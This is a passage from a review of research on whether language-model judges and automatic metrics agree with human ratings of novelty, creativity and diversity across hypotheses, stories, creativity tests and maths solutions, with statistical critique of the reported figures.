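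None of the alternatives to a prompted judge did well. Shared n-grams, embedding distance and several measures of how improbable the text is under a language model all performed near chance. Three leading reward models, trained to predict which answers people prefer in general, also performed near chance, scoring between 47% and 51%.

A standard formula puts these percentages on the same scale as correlations. If a judge's scores and the experts' ratings are jointly normal with correlation r, the judge orders a random pair correctly with probability

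1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.35 corresponds to 61%, Deep Research's score. Gemini's 53% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09. The conversion is rough, because ratings on a nine-point scale are not normally distributed and the test left out pairs that the author had rated equally. Still, it suggests that the judges would not have looked much more skilled if all authors had used the scale in the same way.

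Si and colleagues had reported similar figures in 2024. They measured how often two groups of reviewers agreed on which ideas belonged in the best and worst quarters. The reviewers agreed 56% of the time, and the best of several automated judges agreed with reviewers 53% of the time. Both groups and the judges were assessing overall merit. Because the reviewers agreed so little with each other, no judge could have agreed with them very often.

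### A judge trained on the experts' ratings

The preprint authors' ratings turned out to be more predictable than the prompted judges made them look. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to give each hypothesis a score that reproduces the authors' preferences. The training minimises this loss for each pair:

−log σ(Δ − λm)

Here Δ is the model's score for the preferred hypothesis minus its score for the other one, m is the gap between the author's two ratings, λ sets how much that gap counts, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Without m, this is the Bradley-Terry model. When λ is 1, training pushes the model's two scores much further apart for a pair the author rated 7 and 4 than for a pair rated 5 and 4.

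Five ratings make ten pairs, but Bao and colleagues trained the model on only the four consecutive pairs, because the rest follow from them. When they included the redundant pairs, the model fitted about 90% of its training data but correctly predicted fewer than 60% of new pairs.

Models trained on a single field picked the more novel hypothesis in 69% of test pairs in biology, 67% in medicine, 64% in the social sciences and 60% in chemistry, where data were scarce. One model for all the fields reached 62% to 63% in each, only slightly better than the 61% Deep Research reached by comparing hypotheses directly. However, the trained model scores each hypothesis separately, so the order of a pair cannot affect the result.

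Bao and colleagues report that their models exceed the agreement between human reviewers, which they put at 61%, but this figure comes from a different task and does not show how often a second biologist would agree with the first about these hypotheses. They used review scores for 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science, and measured how often two sets of reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order. The reviewers scored whole papers, not the novelty of hypotheses. Each paper also had its own reviewers, so differences in leniency lowered the agreement, whereas the trained model only had to order two ratings by the same person. By the formula above, 61% corresponds to a correlation of 0.34, which matches the estimate for journal reviewers, so the figure is plausible for peer review.

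The trained model's prompt also included the author's own hypotheses, which an outside reviewer would not have. Authors rated a model's hypothesis as less novel the more it resembled their own, by about 0.3 points for each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity. A model that learned this pattern could predict an author's rating without knowing what is new in the field.

The respondents knew that a model had written every hypothesis. This may have raised or lowered their ratings overall, but it applied to all five hypotheses, so it should matter less when the test compares two of them. A bigger limitation is that all three judges date from 2025, and much stronger models are now available.

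### Newer judges and small panels

The more favourable results come from studies that built or analysed a system for generating ideas and checked its judge on a small sample. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that condenses about 256,000 AI papers into short statements of findings and open problems, which AI agents consult when they look for research ideas. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored the ideas.

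To check Astra's scores, three human experts rated 72 ideas, one from each of six systems in each of 12 research areas, without knowing which system produced which idea. Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. If the pairwise formula applies, a correlation of 0.59 means ordering 70% of pairs correctly, about what the model trained on biologists' ratings achieved.

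These figures are averages over six dimensions, only two of which concern novelty. The first, which Liu and colleagues call conceptual novelty, is whether the idea offers an inspiring new perspective, and the judge rates it without consulting any papers. The second, literature novelty, is what the idea's mechanism adds to related papers found by a search. Astra agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with each other on both of these and on every other dimension except soundness. But the averages don't show how close the agreement was for either kind of novelty.

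Whether Astra is as good as another expert depends on how its correlation of 0.59 with the human scores was calculated. If 0.59 is its average correlation with individual experts, Astra did slightly better than a typical expert, at 0.57. If it is the correlation with the average of all three experts' scores, Astra fell short of the 0.67 expected from a fourth expert.

The ideas also kept the layout and level of detail that each system had given them. Experts and judge may both have rewarded fuller descriptions, which would raise their agreement without either recognising novelty. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, an agent expanded the same ideas into longer proposals without changing the core mechanism. Astra's average score for literature novelty rose from 59.9 to 63.1 out of 100 for one version of the system and from 57.7 to 60.7 for the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that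 a fuller description makes differences from earlier work easier to see.

Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, report novelty separately. They generated 45,000 machine-learning ideas, most of them from prompts that contained eight papers, to test how the choice of papers affects the results. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored novelty from 1 to 5, both relative to the eight papers in the prompt (local novelty) and relative to whatever a web search found (global novelty).

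Three PhD students from the research group rated 20 of the ideas. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the students' average for local novelty and 0.50 for global novelty. The students agreed with each other much less, at 0.42 and 0.14.

Each human score here was the average of three students' ratings, so the ceiling for averaged ratings applies. That ceiling is a correlation of about 0.83 for local novelty and 0.58 for global novelty, and the judge reached more than 80% of each. A fourth student would be expected to agree with the average less closely than the judge did, with correlations of only 0.54 and 0.22. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored overall quality and reached a correlation of 0.31, lower than the 0.61 or so expected of a fourth student.

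Local novelty is better measured than global novelty but matters less to a scientist. To score it, a judge compares one text with eight others, so an idea can score well and still repeat a paper outside those eight. When Wang and colleagues let four newer models reason before writing, the average local novelty of the models' ideas rose from 3.16 to 3.37, while global novelty, which they checked on two topics, fell from 2.29 to 2.21.

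In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had models look for solutions to research problems by drawing analogies with other fields, such as treating a drug implant as a leaking underground tank. They compared this with two simpler prompts, one that asked for solutions from other fields without an analogy and one that just asked for solutions. A judge that consulted related literature rated 50% to 69% of the analogy-based solutions as novel, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 22% to 38% of the other cross-field solutions and 2% to 9% of those from the simplest prompt.

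Shen and colleagues report that this judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. In a separate test, people compared solutions from the two cross-field methods and found the analogy-based solution more novel 78% of the time. People and the judge therefore agreed on which method produces more novel solutions on average, which is easier to judge than which of two solutions from the same method is more novel.

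### Why the results differ

| Study | Sample | Human scores | Judge with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | 25,139 rating sets | One author per hypothesis | At most 0.35 | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues, average of six dimensions | 72 ideas | Three experts | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Wang and colleagues, local novelty | 20 ideas | Average of three PhD students | 0.68 | 0.42 |
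| Wang and colleagues, global novelty | 20 ideas | Average of three PhD students | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Chance could account for some of the spread. With 20 ideas, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.77, and a correlation of 0.68 has one of 0.34 to 0.86. A judge whose true correlation was 0.35 would score 0.50 or more in about one in five samples of this size. The ceilings are just as uncertain because they rest on the same 20 ideas. With 72 ideas, a correlation of 0.59 has an interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.72. In the preprint study, sampling error is only about 0.01.

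Chance alone doesn't explain the correlation of 0.68 on the students' 20 ideas. Wang and colleagues also tested the same judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, on RINoBench, a benchmark of research ideas that come with related papers and reference scores for novelty. On the 277 ideas in its test set, with the prompt and settings used for local novelty, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.17. A judge with a true correlation of 0.17 would reach 0.68 on 20 ideas less than 1% of the time. Something about the ideas or the human scores must have made the students' sample easier to judge.

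Stronger judges agree more with experts, but the size of the gain varies. On the 72 ideas in Liu and colleagues' check, the correlation with experts rose from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of five judges, to 0.59 for Astra. On RINoBench, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.09, GPT-5 scored 0.14, and six configurations of GPT-5.6 scored between 0.17 and 0.21. The preprint study's figure of 0.35 would probably rise if the study were repeated with current judges, but the RINoBench results give no reason to expect it to reach 0.6.

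The experts also differed in what they knew. A preprint author knows which ideas the field has tried and which ones colleagues rejected without publishing, while the judge had a paragraph of background and at most a web search. The PhD students and their judge read the same eight papers, plus five more found by a search. People and models that work from the same documents have more reason to agree. High agreement in that case shows that the judge can read and compare papers, but it is weaker evidence that the judge would notice if a whole subfield had already explored the idea.

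A correlation also depends on how much the ideas vary in novelty. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and the ideas' true novelty has a standard deviation of 2 points, the judge's scores will correlate with true novelty at 0.89. If true novelty has a standard deviation of only half a point, the same judge's scores will correlate with it at 0.45. Shen and colleagues' three methods produced solutions that ranged from well-known tools to remote analogies. For the problem of predicting how proteins fold, the plain prompt often returned AlphaFold, the best-known existing system, which any judge with access to the literature should recognise as old. The paired hypotheses in the preprint study were much closer together, since both answered the same puzzle. A judge has to make the same kind of comparison when it picks the best of several ideas on one topic or supplies rewards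 for training.

Agreement between model judges does not show that they agree with people. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 score the local novelty of the same 750 ideas. Agreement between their scores was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. The three students' scores, on a different and smaller set, correlated at only 0.42. The judges may read more carefully than the students, or they may share preferences that people do not have.

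The samples behind the favourable correlations contained no human ideas. Liu and colleagues compared Astra with experts on 72 ideas that Astra had written, and models also wrote the 20 ideas that the PhD students rated. A correlation within such a sample cannot show whether a judge prefers model-written ideas, because adding the same bonus to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. A judge could rank ideas perfectly within each group but add 2.3 points to every model idea (Gemini's gap in the preprint study), and so place a weak model idea above a stronger human one. A judge used to choose between human and model proposals therefore needs to be tested on a sample that includes both.

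In training, the policy writes every answer in the group, so a bonus that all of them receive disappears when the program subtracts the group's average. The bonus would matter if it came from a feature common in model-written ideas, such as unfamiliar technical phrasing, because some answers would have more of that feature than others and the policy would learn to add it.

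## Stories and creativity tests: do judges recognise originality?

No search can settle whether a story is original, though a literature search can show that a research idea is old. Nearly every plot resembles earlier ones, and readers disagree about how much a fresh voice or ending makes up for a familiar plot. Researchers therefore compare judges' assessments of creative text with readers' opinions, and the results depend on what they asked the readers. Some asked which story people liked better, some asked how creative a text was, and a few asked about originality separately.

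### What readers like

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these collections, records only preferences. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories for a shared prompt and vote for the ones they like. Each item is a pair of stories for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better.

Stories posted early collect more votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They also required at least 10 votes per story and a vote gap of at least 25%. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training. Filtering helped more than adding data. A small model trained on about a million pairs without the length correction reached only 70% accuracy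 on the test pairs, and it usually chose the longer story.

Among untrained judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, matching the votes on 73% of pairs. Other leading models of early 2025 scored about 70%, and the smallest open ones just under 60%. Fein and colleagues trained small open models on the older pairs in three ways. A model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to score each story separately reached 78%, and a model trained to read both stories and answer "A" or "B" did equally well. A third model, which also compared both stories but was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, reached only 72%.

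Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories. Judges were right more often when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of an explanation had little to do with whether the verdict was correct. The source of the reasoning may also have mattered, because GPT-4.1 wrote the examples and matched the votes only 70% of the time. A model that learned to argue like GPT-4.1 may have learned its preferences too.

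The trained scorer did much worse on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 prompts, the scorer picked the best and worst of 64 for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. They preferred the scorer's top pick 57% of the time and its bottom pick 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. If scores and readers' tastes follow normal distributions, the best and worst of 64 stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart in score. With a gap that large, a scorer would need a correlation of only 0.06 with a reader's taste to match this result. The stories may have been too similar for anyone to rank, or crowd workers and Reddit voters may like different things.

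Voters probably reward originality to some extent. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they noticed that winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. But a funny story with a stock plot can beat a strange one that is hard to follow, so the 78% figure doesn't measure how well a model recognises originality.

### How creative is it?

In *Evaluating Text Creativity Across Diverse Domains*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had thirty annotators rate the creativity of jokes, lyrics, poems, prose and answers to everyday requests, mostly in Chinese, on a four-point scale. They counted two responses to the same instruction as different if their average ratings were more than 0.3 apart and as tied if they were less than 0.1 apart, which gave about 3,000 test pairs.

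In a trial with 400 pairs of texts, agreement among three human annotators rose from 0.59 to 0.75 (where 1 is perfect) when they could see the instruction that both texts answered. For example, "Your neighbor's alarm" means little alone, but it is a witty answer when the question is what wakes you up besides an alarm.

Cao and colleagues then trained a judge, CrEval, to compare two texts. Human ratings for a million examples would have been too expensive, so they assumed that a stronger model writes more creative answers than a weaker one, and that a prompt asking for creativity produces more creative answers than a plain one. Annotators agreed with the first assumption in 87% of the pairs they checked and with the second in 81%. On the human-rated test, the larger version of CrEval reached a kappa of 0.61, up from 0.52 for the 14-billion-parameter model it started from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet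 also reached 0.61 without special training, and GPT-4o reached 0.52.

Part of CrEval's score may come from recognising who wrote a text, since its training labels depend on the writer and the test set mixes human texts with GPT-4o-mini's. It did poorly on 213 pairs of forum stories with different numbers of likes. The smaller version picked the story with more likes in 46% of pairs, and OpenAI's o3, the best judge on this set, did so in 56%. Judges could also call a tie, which counted as an error. Likes again measure preference, so some of the drop may come from testing something other than creativity. Even the main test doesn't isolate originality, because annotators who rate "creativity" usually reward quality too.

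### Is it original?

In 2024 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues published 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories, including three about originality: whether the story is free of clichés, whether its form is original, and whether an average reader would get a unique idea from it. Ten creative-writing experts applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts judging each story. Twelve of the stories came from the *New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the rest from summaries of the same plots. The magazine's stories passed the "unique idea" test 75% of the time, compared with between 0% and 19% for the models' stories. When the same three models acted as judges, their agreement with the experts on the originality tests, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.01 to 0.31.

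Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, used these verdicts to build a judge that adapts to each expert's taste. It works in three steps:

1. A small model predicts the verdict from the story, the question and a number that identifies the expert.
2. It predicts again after reading the expert's written explanation. The change in its prediction is the "curiosity score".
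3. A second model receives the story, the question and the curiosity score, and predicts the expert's yes or no.

On five of the tests, including the three about originality, the predictions correlated with the experts' verdicts at 0.52 to 0.61, depending on model size. GPT-5, given one example of the same expert's judgement, reached 0.24. It answered "no" too often and passed only 26% of the stories that the expert had passed.

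The comparison is probably unfair to GPT-5, because the formula for the curiosity score requires an explanation, and an explanation usually reveals the verdict. However, the paper's description of how the judge makes new predictions mentions only the story and the question. A plain classifier trained without explanations did slightly better than the curiosity-driven judge at the two smallest model sizes (0.59 and 0.60) and worse at the two largest.

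Based on the published pass rates, a much simpler predictor, given only the question and whether a person or a model wrote the story, would reach a correlation of about 0.63 with these verdicts. The results therefore don't show that the judge learned anyone's taste. The method also numbers the experts 1 to 3 although ten took part, so the same number probably stands for several people.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityPrism*, report better results on the 36 model-written stories. They showed an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, one passing and one failing story for each test, then evaluated its judgements with the Alternative Annotator Test. This procedure leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining experts as well as the omitted expert does, within a margin of 0.2. A judge passes if it succeeds for more than half of the experts. Qwen passed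 on all three originality tests.

A judge could pass easily, however, because the experts rejected most of these stories. One that always answered "no" would have matched an expert's verdict on about 90% of the stories for the "unique idea" test, 96% for form and 78% for clichés. The prompt pushed Qwen towards answering "no" by telling it to be "extra harsh".

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, used much newer models. They collected 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models write 100 more. People and a large open-source model rated every story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including novelty, originality and creativity, without knowing who wrote it.

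People rated the human and model stories almost equally for originality, with averages of 3.13 and 3.18. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.68 and every model story a perfect 5. For novelty, people gave the human stories an average of 3.03 and the model stories 3.18, while the judge gave them 4.20 and 4.90. The model stories' originality scores would provide no training signal as rewards in GRPO because they are identical.

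The judge's scores varied more on the human stories, but they agreed only weakly with readers' opinions. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between the judge and readers was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise and not significantly different from zero for novelty. It was highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, meaning how detailed a story is. The judge's creativity scores also followed elaboration most closely, whereas people's creativity ratings mainly followed novelty, originality, surprise and value. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, so a stronger one might do better.

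### Measures that contradict each other

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with three automatic measures. The first, perplexity, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text's words. The second, the Creativity Index, is based on the share of words that are not part of any long run of words found on the web. The third detects common sentence patterns, such as a particular sequence of nouns and verbs.

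Lu and colleagues tested all four on film plots written by people or models, on unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems, and on accepted and rejected research papers. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the group they labelled creative.

| Measure | Film plots | Practical problems | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index (higher = more creative) | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
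| Perplexity (higher = more creative) | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common sentence pattern (lower = more creative) | 77% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 55% / 63% |
| Judge's score (higher = more creative) | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

The Creativity Index separates human plots from model plots but fails on the other two sets. The difference in perplexity is slightly in the wrong direction for plots, and the difference in sentence patterns is in the wrong direction for practical problems. The Creativity Index also depends on its settings. With one web collection as the reference, the gap between human and model plots was 0.18 when Lu and colleagues counted runs of five words or more, but 0.05 when they averaged over minimum lengths from five to eleven. On Tutone and colleagues' stories, the index's correlation with human ratings did not exceed 0.11 for any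 of the 11 qualities.

Lu and colleagues call the judge only marginally better than guessing, but for plots that result depends on how they used its scores. They counted a plot as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both originality and logic. Only 3 of the 150 human plots and none of the model plots met this standard, so accuracy was 51%. The scores themselves separate the two groups better than this. Based on the averages in the table, and if the scores are roughly normal, the judge would rate a random human plot above a random model plot about 76% of the time. When annotators compared 100 such pairs, they chose the human plot in 88.

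On the practical problems, the judge gave one of the two labels far too often, and its verdicts were unstable. Changing the question from whether a solution was "conventional" to whether it was "unconventional" produced contradictory verdicts for about 20% of solutions. Lu and colleagues also ran the judge three times on the same 20 cases. It gave the same verdict every time in only 40% of them, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin.

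Lu and colleagues' judge rated human plots higher, while Tutone and colleagues' judge rated model stories higher. The texts could explain the difference, since Lu and colleagues compared synopses of real films with plots by older models, and Tutone and colleagues compared amateur stories with stories by recent models. Evidently, not every judge prefers model-written text in every kind of writing.

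### Unusual uses for a bowl

Judges do better on the alternate uses test, a 1960s creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object. Playing a bowl as a drum, for example, would score higher than eating soup from it. Cao and colleagues took uses for a bowl that people had already rated for creativity and made 541 pairs whose ratings differed by more than two points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human ratings on 85% of these pairs, compared with 52% on the forum stories. Agreement was 84% for o3 and 78% for the smaller CrEval.

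Hou and colleagues had three researchers rate 88 uses for 20 objects. The researchers' agreement was 0.65 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-4.1 passed the Alternative Annotator Test with a margin of 0.15.

Judging uses for a bowl is simpler than judging a story. Each answer is a short phrase, and everyone knows what a bowl is normally for, so people and judges compare the answer with the same ordinary uses. The two uses in each pair also differed widely in originality, so the test doesn't show whether a judge could choose between two fairly unusual ones.

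Related tests with longer answers were harder to score, such as one that asks people or models to describe what would happen if humans could no longer sleep. Hou and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to wordy answers, including ones padded with greetings, and didn't mark down answers that repeated one idea in different words. They reduced both problems by removing the padding before scoring. They dropped the originality rating from these tests because their human annotators agreed too little about it.

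### Poor judges or different tastes?

Individual readers disagree a great deal. Cao and colleagues report a reliability of 0.92 for their creativity ratings, but that figure describes the average of 30 people. If all 30 rated every text, the formula for averaged ratings implies that two individuals' ratings correlated at only about 0.28. But differences in taste can't be the main reason the judges fell short on this test, because a judge that matched the annotators' common opinion exactly would correlate with their average at 0.96.

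The experts clearly rated the magazine's stories as more original than the models'. But their verdicts on the 48 short stories suggest that, when judging original form and freedom from clichés, they did not agree about which of the magazine's stories, or which of a given model's, were the original ones. If they had agreed only about how often stories from each source (the magazine or one of the three models) deserve to pass, and had otherwise answered at random, their kappa would have been about 0.45 for original form and 0.47 for freedom from clichés. The actual values were 0.41 and 0.40. Only on the "unique idea" test was the actual kappa, 0.66, well above what the source alone would produce (0.43).

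Differences in readers' taste cannot explain why the early judges failed even to tell the magazine's stories from the models', or why Tutone and colleagues' judge gave all 100 model stories full marks for originality. But when a judge has to choose between two stories by the same model, readers may have no common opinion for it to match.

This would also fit a pattern noted in a survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026). Judges' ratings correlate highly with people's when ranking whole story-writing systems, but only weakly to moderately for single stories. Averaging over many stories cancels much of the disagreement between readers. Researchers could separate taste from carelessness by asking the same readers to rate the same stories again some weeks later. If readers' new ratings match their own earlier ones much better than they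 match other readers' ratings, their tastes differ, and a judge would need information about whose taste it is meant to predict.

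## Sets of answers: do judges see the differences people see?

Judging how varied a set of answers is mainly means deciding which of them are really the same. Readers may agree that two stories have the same plot even when they disagree about whether either is original. Model judges usually agree with people more closely on diversity than on novelty, but the studies are small, and most test pairs of answers instead of whole sets.

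### Would a second answer help?

For the *NoveltyBench* classifier, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by whether the second would still be useful to someone who had read the first. They trained the classifier on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 100. It outperformed word-overlap measures and two OpenAI models trained on the same labels.

The paper gives two figures for the classifier's accuracy, 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. Both come with an F1 score of 0.811, which accounts for both pairs wrongly called equivalent and pairs wrongly called different. Either accuracy is possible with that F1 score, but the classifiers would be very different. Out of every 100 pairs, a classifier with 79% accuracy would be right on about 45 of one kind (equivalent or different) and 34 of the other. At 71%, it would be right on about 62 of one kind and only 9 of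 the other. Zhang and colleagues report no agreement rate between annotators, so neither figure can be compared with how well a second person would do.

The classifier's verdicts become a count of groups. Suppose a user asks for a present for a friend who cooks, and a model gives six answers: a chef's knife, a good kitchen knife, a cookery class, a Japanese knife, a pasta-making class and a set of spices. The program handles them in order:

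1. The chef's knife starts group A.
2. The kitchen knife matches it and joins A.
3. The cookery class matches nothing and starts group B.
4. The program compares the Japanese knife with a random member of A, finds a match and adds it to A.
5. The pasta class doesn't match A but matches B, so it joins B.
6. The spices start group C.

The score is three. If the classifier had wrongly treated the Japanese knife as different from the others, that answer would have started a fourth group.

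Such errors push scores towards the middle of the scale. If each comparison had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, ten answers that were all the same would form about 2 groups on average, and ten that were all different would form about 5.5. On the benchmark, models averaged between 1.76 groups (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 6.74 (Llama 3.2 1B) from ten answers. That range is wider than a 20% error rate would allow, so the classifier must be more accurate than that on many of the answers models give.

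*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) extends the method to mathematics, with a classifier that reached 89% accuracy on 200 held-out examples.

A difference that matters for one kind of request may be trivial for another. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) therefore defines diversity differently for each type of task. When GPT-4o was given these definitions, its diversity scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human label, compared with 0.76 for embedding distance and 0.59 for *NoveltyBench*'s measure. GPT-4o had an advantage, because the human labels followed the same task-dependent approach. Even with a definition, annotators disagreed on some tasks about what it covered. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.67 overall but ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 across types of task.

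### The same approach or another one?

In mathematics, it is easier to say what should count as a difference. Lee and colleagues took 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and chose four pairs of correct, model-written solutions to each. They judged that the two solutions used the same approach in two of the pairs and different approaches in the other two. Seventeen graduate students then labelled the pairs "same approach" or "different approach" without seeing Lee and colleagues' labels. Two students labelled each pair.

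The students agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%. About half the pairs were of each kind, so chance agreement would be about 50%, which makes the kappa roughly 0.6. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. The researchers settled the 16 disputes themselves and used the resulting 80 labels as the reference.

GPT-5.2 matched the reference on 85% of the pairs. On the 64 pairs where the students agreed, it made two errors. This is strong evidence that it can recognise clear cases, though with so few pairs its true accuracy on them could be from about 89% to over 99%.

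The judge was slightly less accurate than an average student. It matched the settled labels on 85% of pairs, while the students averaged 90%. They were right on all 64 pairs they agreed on and, on average, on half of the 16 they disputed, because one of the two students must have been right. Lee and colleagues call the judge's 85% comparable to the students' 80%, but that 80% is how often one student agreed with another. Measuring both against the labels does favour the students, because their own answers helped to set the labels.

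Ten of the judge's 12 errors were on the disputed pairs, where it matched the authors' decision only 6 times out of 16. Two students had split on these pairs and the authors cast the deciding vote, so it's hard to call these errors mistakes. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also scored 85% overall but did worse on the pairs that people find easy. It made seven errors on the clear pairs, compared with the first judge's two, and five on the disputed ones.

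In use, the judge has a harder task than labelling pairs. It sorts up to 64 solutions to a problem into groups, in batches of at most eight, then takes one representative from each group and sorts those. If it puts a representative in the wrong group, it also misplaces every solution the representative stands for. The students' labels don't test this process, and they come from problems chosen because they allow clearly different solutions. Lee and colleagues' filter found at least three workable approaches for only a third of the MATH problems.

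A plain count of approaches ignores how evenly the solutions are spread across them. Lee and colleagues instead estimate how many approaches a random sample of 16 correct solutions would contain. For example, if ten solutions split eight to two between two approaches, a random sample of four will contain 1.67 approaches on average, compared with 1.95 if they split five to five. The plain count is two in both cases, but a user who asks for only a few solutions is more likely to see both approaches when the split is even.

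### Why word and embedding measures go wrong

Lee and colleagues used the same human labels to test two measures that take less compute, overlap in two-word runs and embedding distance. Both sometimes rated two versions of one approach as further apart than two different approaches. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but did the algebra differently, while a third used another method in similar notation. Both measures rated the two discriminant solutions as further apart than a pair that used different methods.

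One cause is that most correct solutions to a problem restate its conditions, define the same quantities and present the answer in the same format. Lee and colleagues measured this overlap by finding the share of correct solutions that contain each word of a solution, then averaging those shares. The average was 61% for the median problem. On problems with more overlap than this, both measures were much worse at telling approaches apart, because only a small part of the text reveals the approach.

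The other cause is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues had solutions rewritten without changing the approach, first with small changes to wording or notation, then with a different overall presentation as well. The small changes alone pushed pairs with the same approach further apart than original pairs with different approaches. Changing the presentation added little further distance.

They then tested whether five measures could identify which of two sets contained more approaches. The measures included word overlap, embeddings, the share of distinct equations, and a method that uses a language model to split each solution into steps before comparing them. Each set held four solutions. The first tier compared sets with one and two approaches, the second two and three, and the third three and four. All the measures did well on the first tier but were much less accurate on the others. The results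 were similar with other embedding models, with sets of six solutions, and with harder problems.

Part of that fall is arithmetic. Four solutions make six pairs, and the number of pairs that differ in approach rises unevenly:

| Approaches in the set | How the four solutions divide | Pairs that differ, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 0 |
| Two | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Three | 2 + 1 + 1 | 5 |
| Four | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 6 |

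Going from one approach to two changes four pairs of answers, but each further approach changes only one. For a measure that averages the distances between pairs, the difference is therefore four times smaller in the later tiers, and the same amount of noise more easily hides it. For a judge that counts groups, the difference is one in every tier.

The tiered test also treats GPT-5.2's grouping as the right answer. If GPT-5.2 wrongly splits one approach into two, the test penalises a measure that correctly treats them as one. The test shows that the measures disagree with GPT-5.2 about fine differences, but only the 80 labelled pairs compare GPT-5.2's judgements with people's.

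Embeddings do better when the contrast is coarse. Tevet and Berant published a test in 2021 of whether a measure can separate sets that people consider diverse from sets they don't. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses it to assess a newer measure, which scores a set by how unlikely each answer is, according to a language model, given the earlier ones. The newer measure tracked the human labels but was 4 to 21 percentage points less accurate than a sentence-embedding measure.

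### Stories with the same plot

One way to measure the diversity of a set of stories is to label each story separately and count the different labels. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) does this for genre, tone and style. On 100 samples, human annotators agreed with each other on 91.6% of all labels, including some about quality, and the judge agreed with people on 89.9%. On the diversity labels alone, the judge agreed with the annotators slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but the paper notes that the judge was compared with their combined verdict, which is easier to match than one person's. The labels are also coarse. Two ghost stories with different plots can get the same labels, and one plot told in two tones can get different ones.

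*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) tries to measure differences in plot directly. Its judge, GPT-5 mini, treats each story in a set as a graph whose points are characters, places and events, and whose links record who did what to whom and in what order. Names are replaced with labels such as "Character1", so renaming the hero doesn't change the graph. The judge then estimates the smallest number of additions, deletions and relabellings that would turn one graph into another, and divides it by the size of the larger graph to get a distance. In the paper's examples, a paraphrase of a three-sentence story is at distance 0 from the original, "the cat chased the dog" is 0.25 from "the dog chased the cat", and a story with its events reordered is 0.45 from the original.

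To test the measure, Sahu and colleagues built pairs of stories at four levels of difference: an identical copy, a copy with half its words replaced by synonyms, a copy with the events reversed, and a story from another prompt. The judge's distances correlated with this ranking at 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the best embedding measure and 0.51 for Self-BLEU. The researchers set the ranking themselves rather than basing it on readers' opinions. It also treats a copy with synonyms as more different than an exact copy, although the measure is supposed to ignore synonym changes. A judge that ignored them perfectly would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.95.

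GPT-5 mini isn't required to write the graphs down, so its distances might not reflect any graph. To check, Sahu and colleagues had a model extract the graphs and a conventional program compute the distances. Over 50 stories, the two methods gave nearly the same average. This is limited evidence, because two methods can agree on average and still disagree about which stories are alike.

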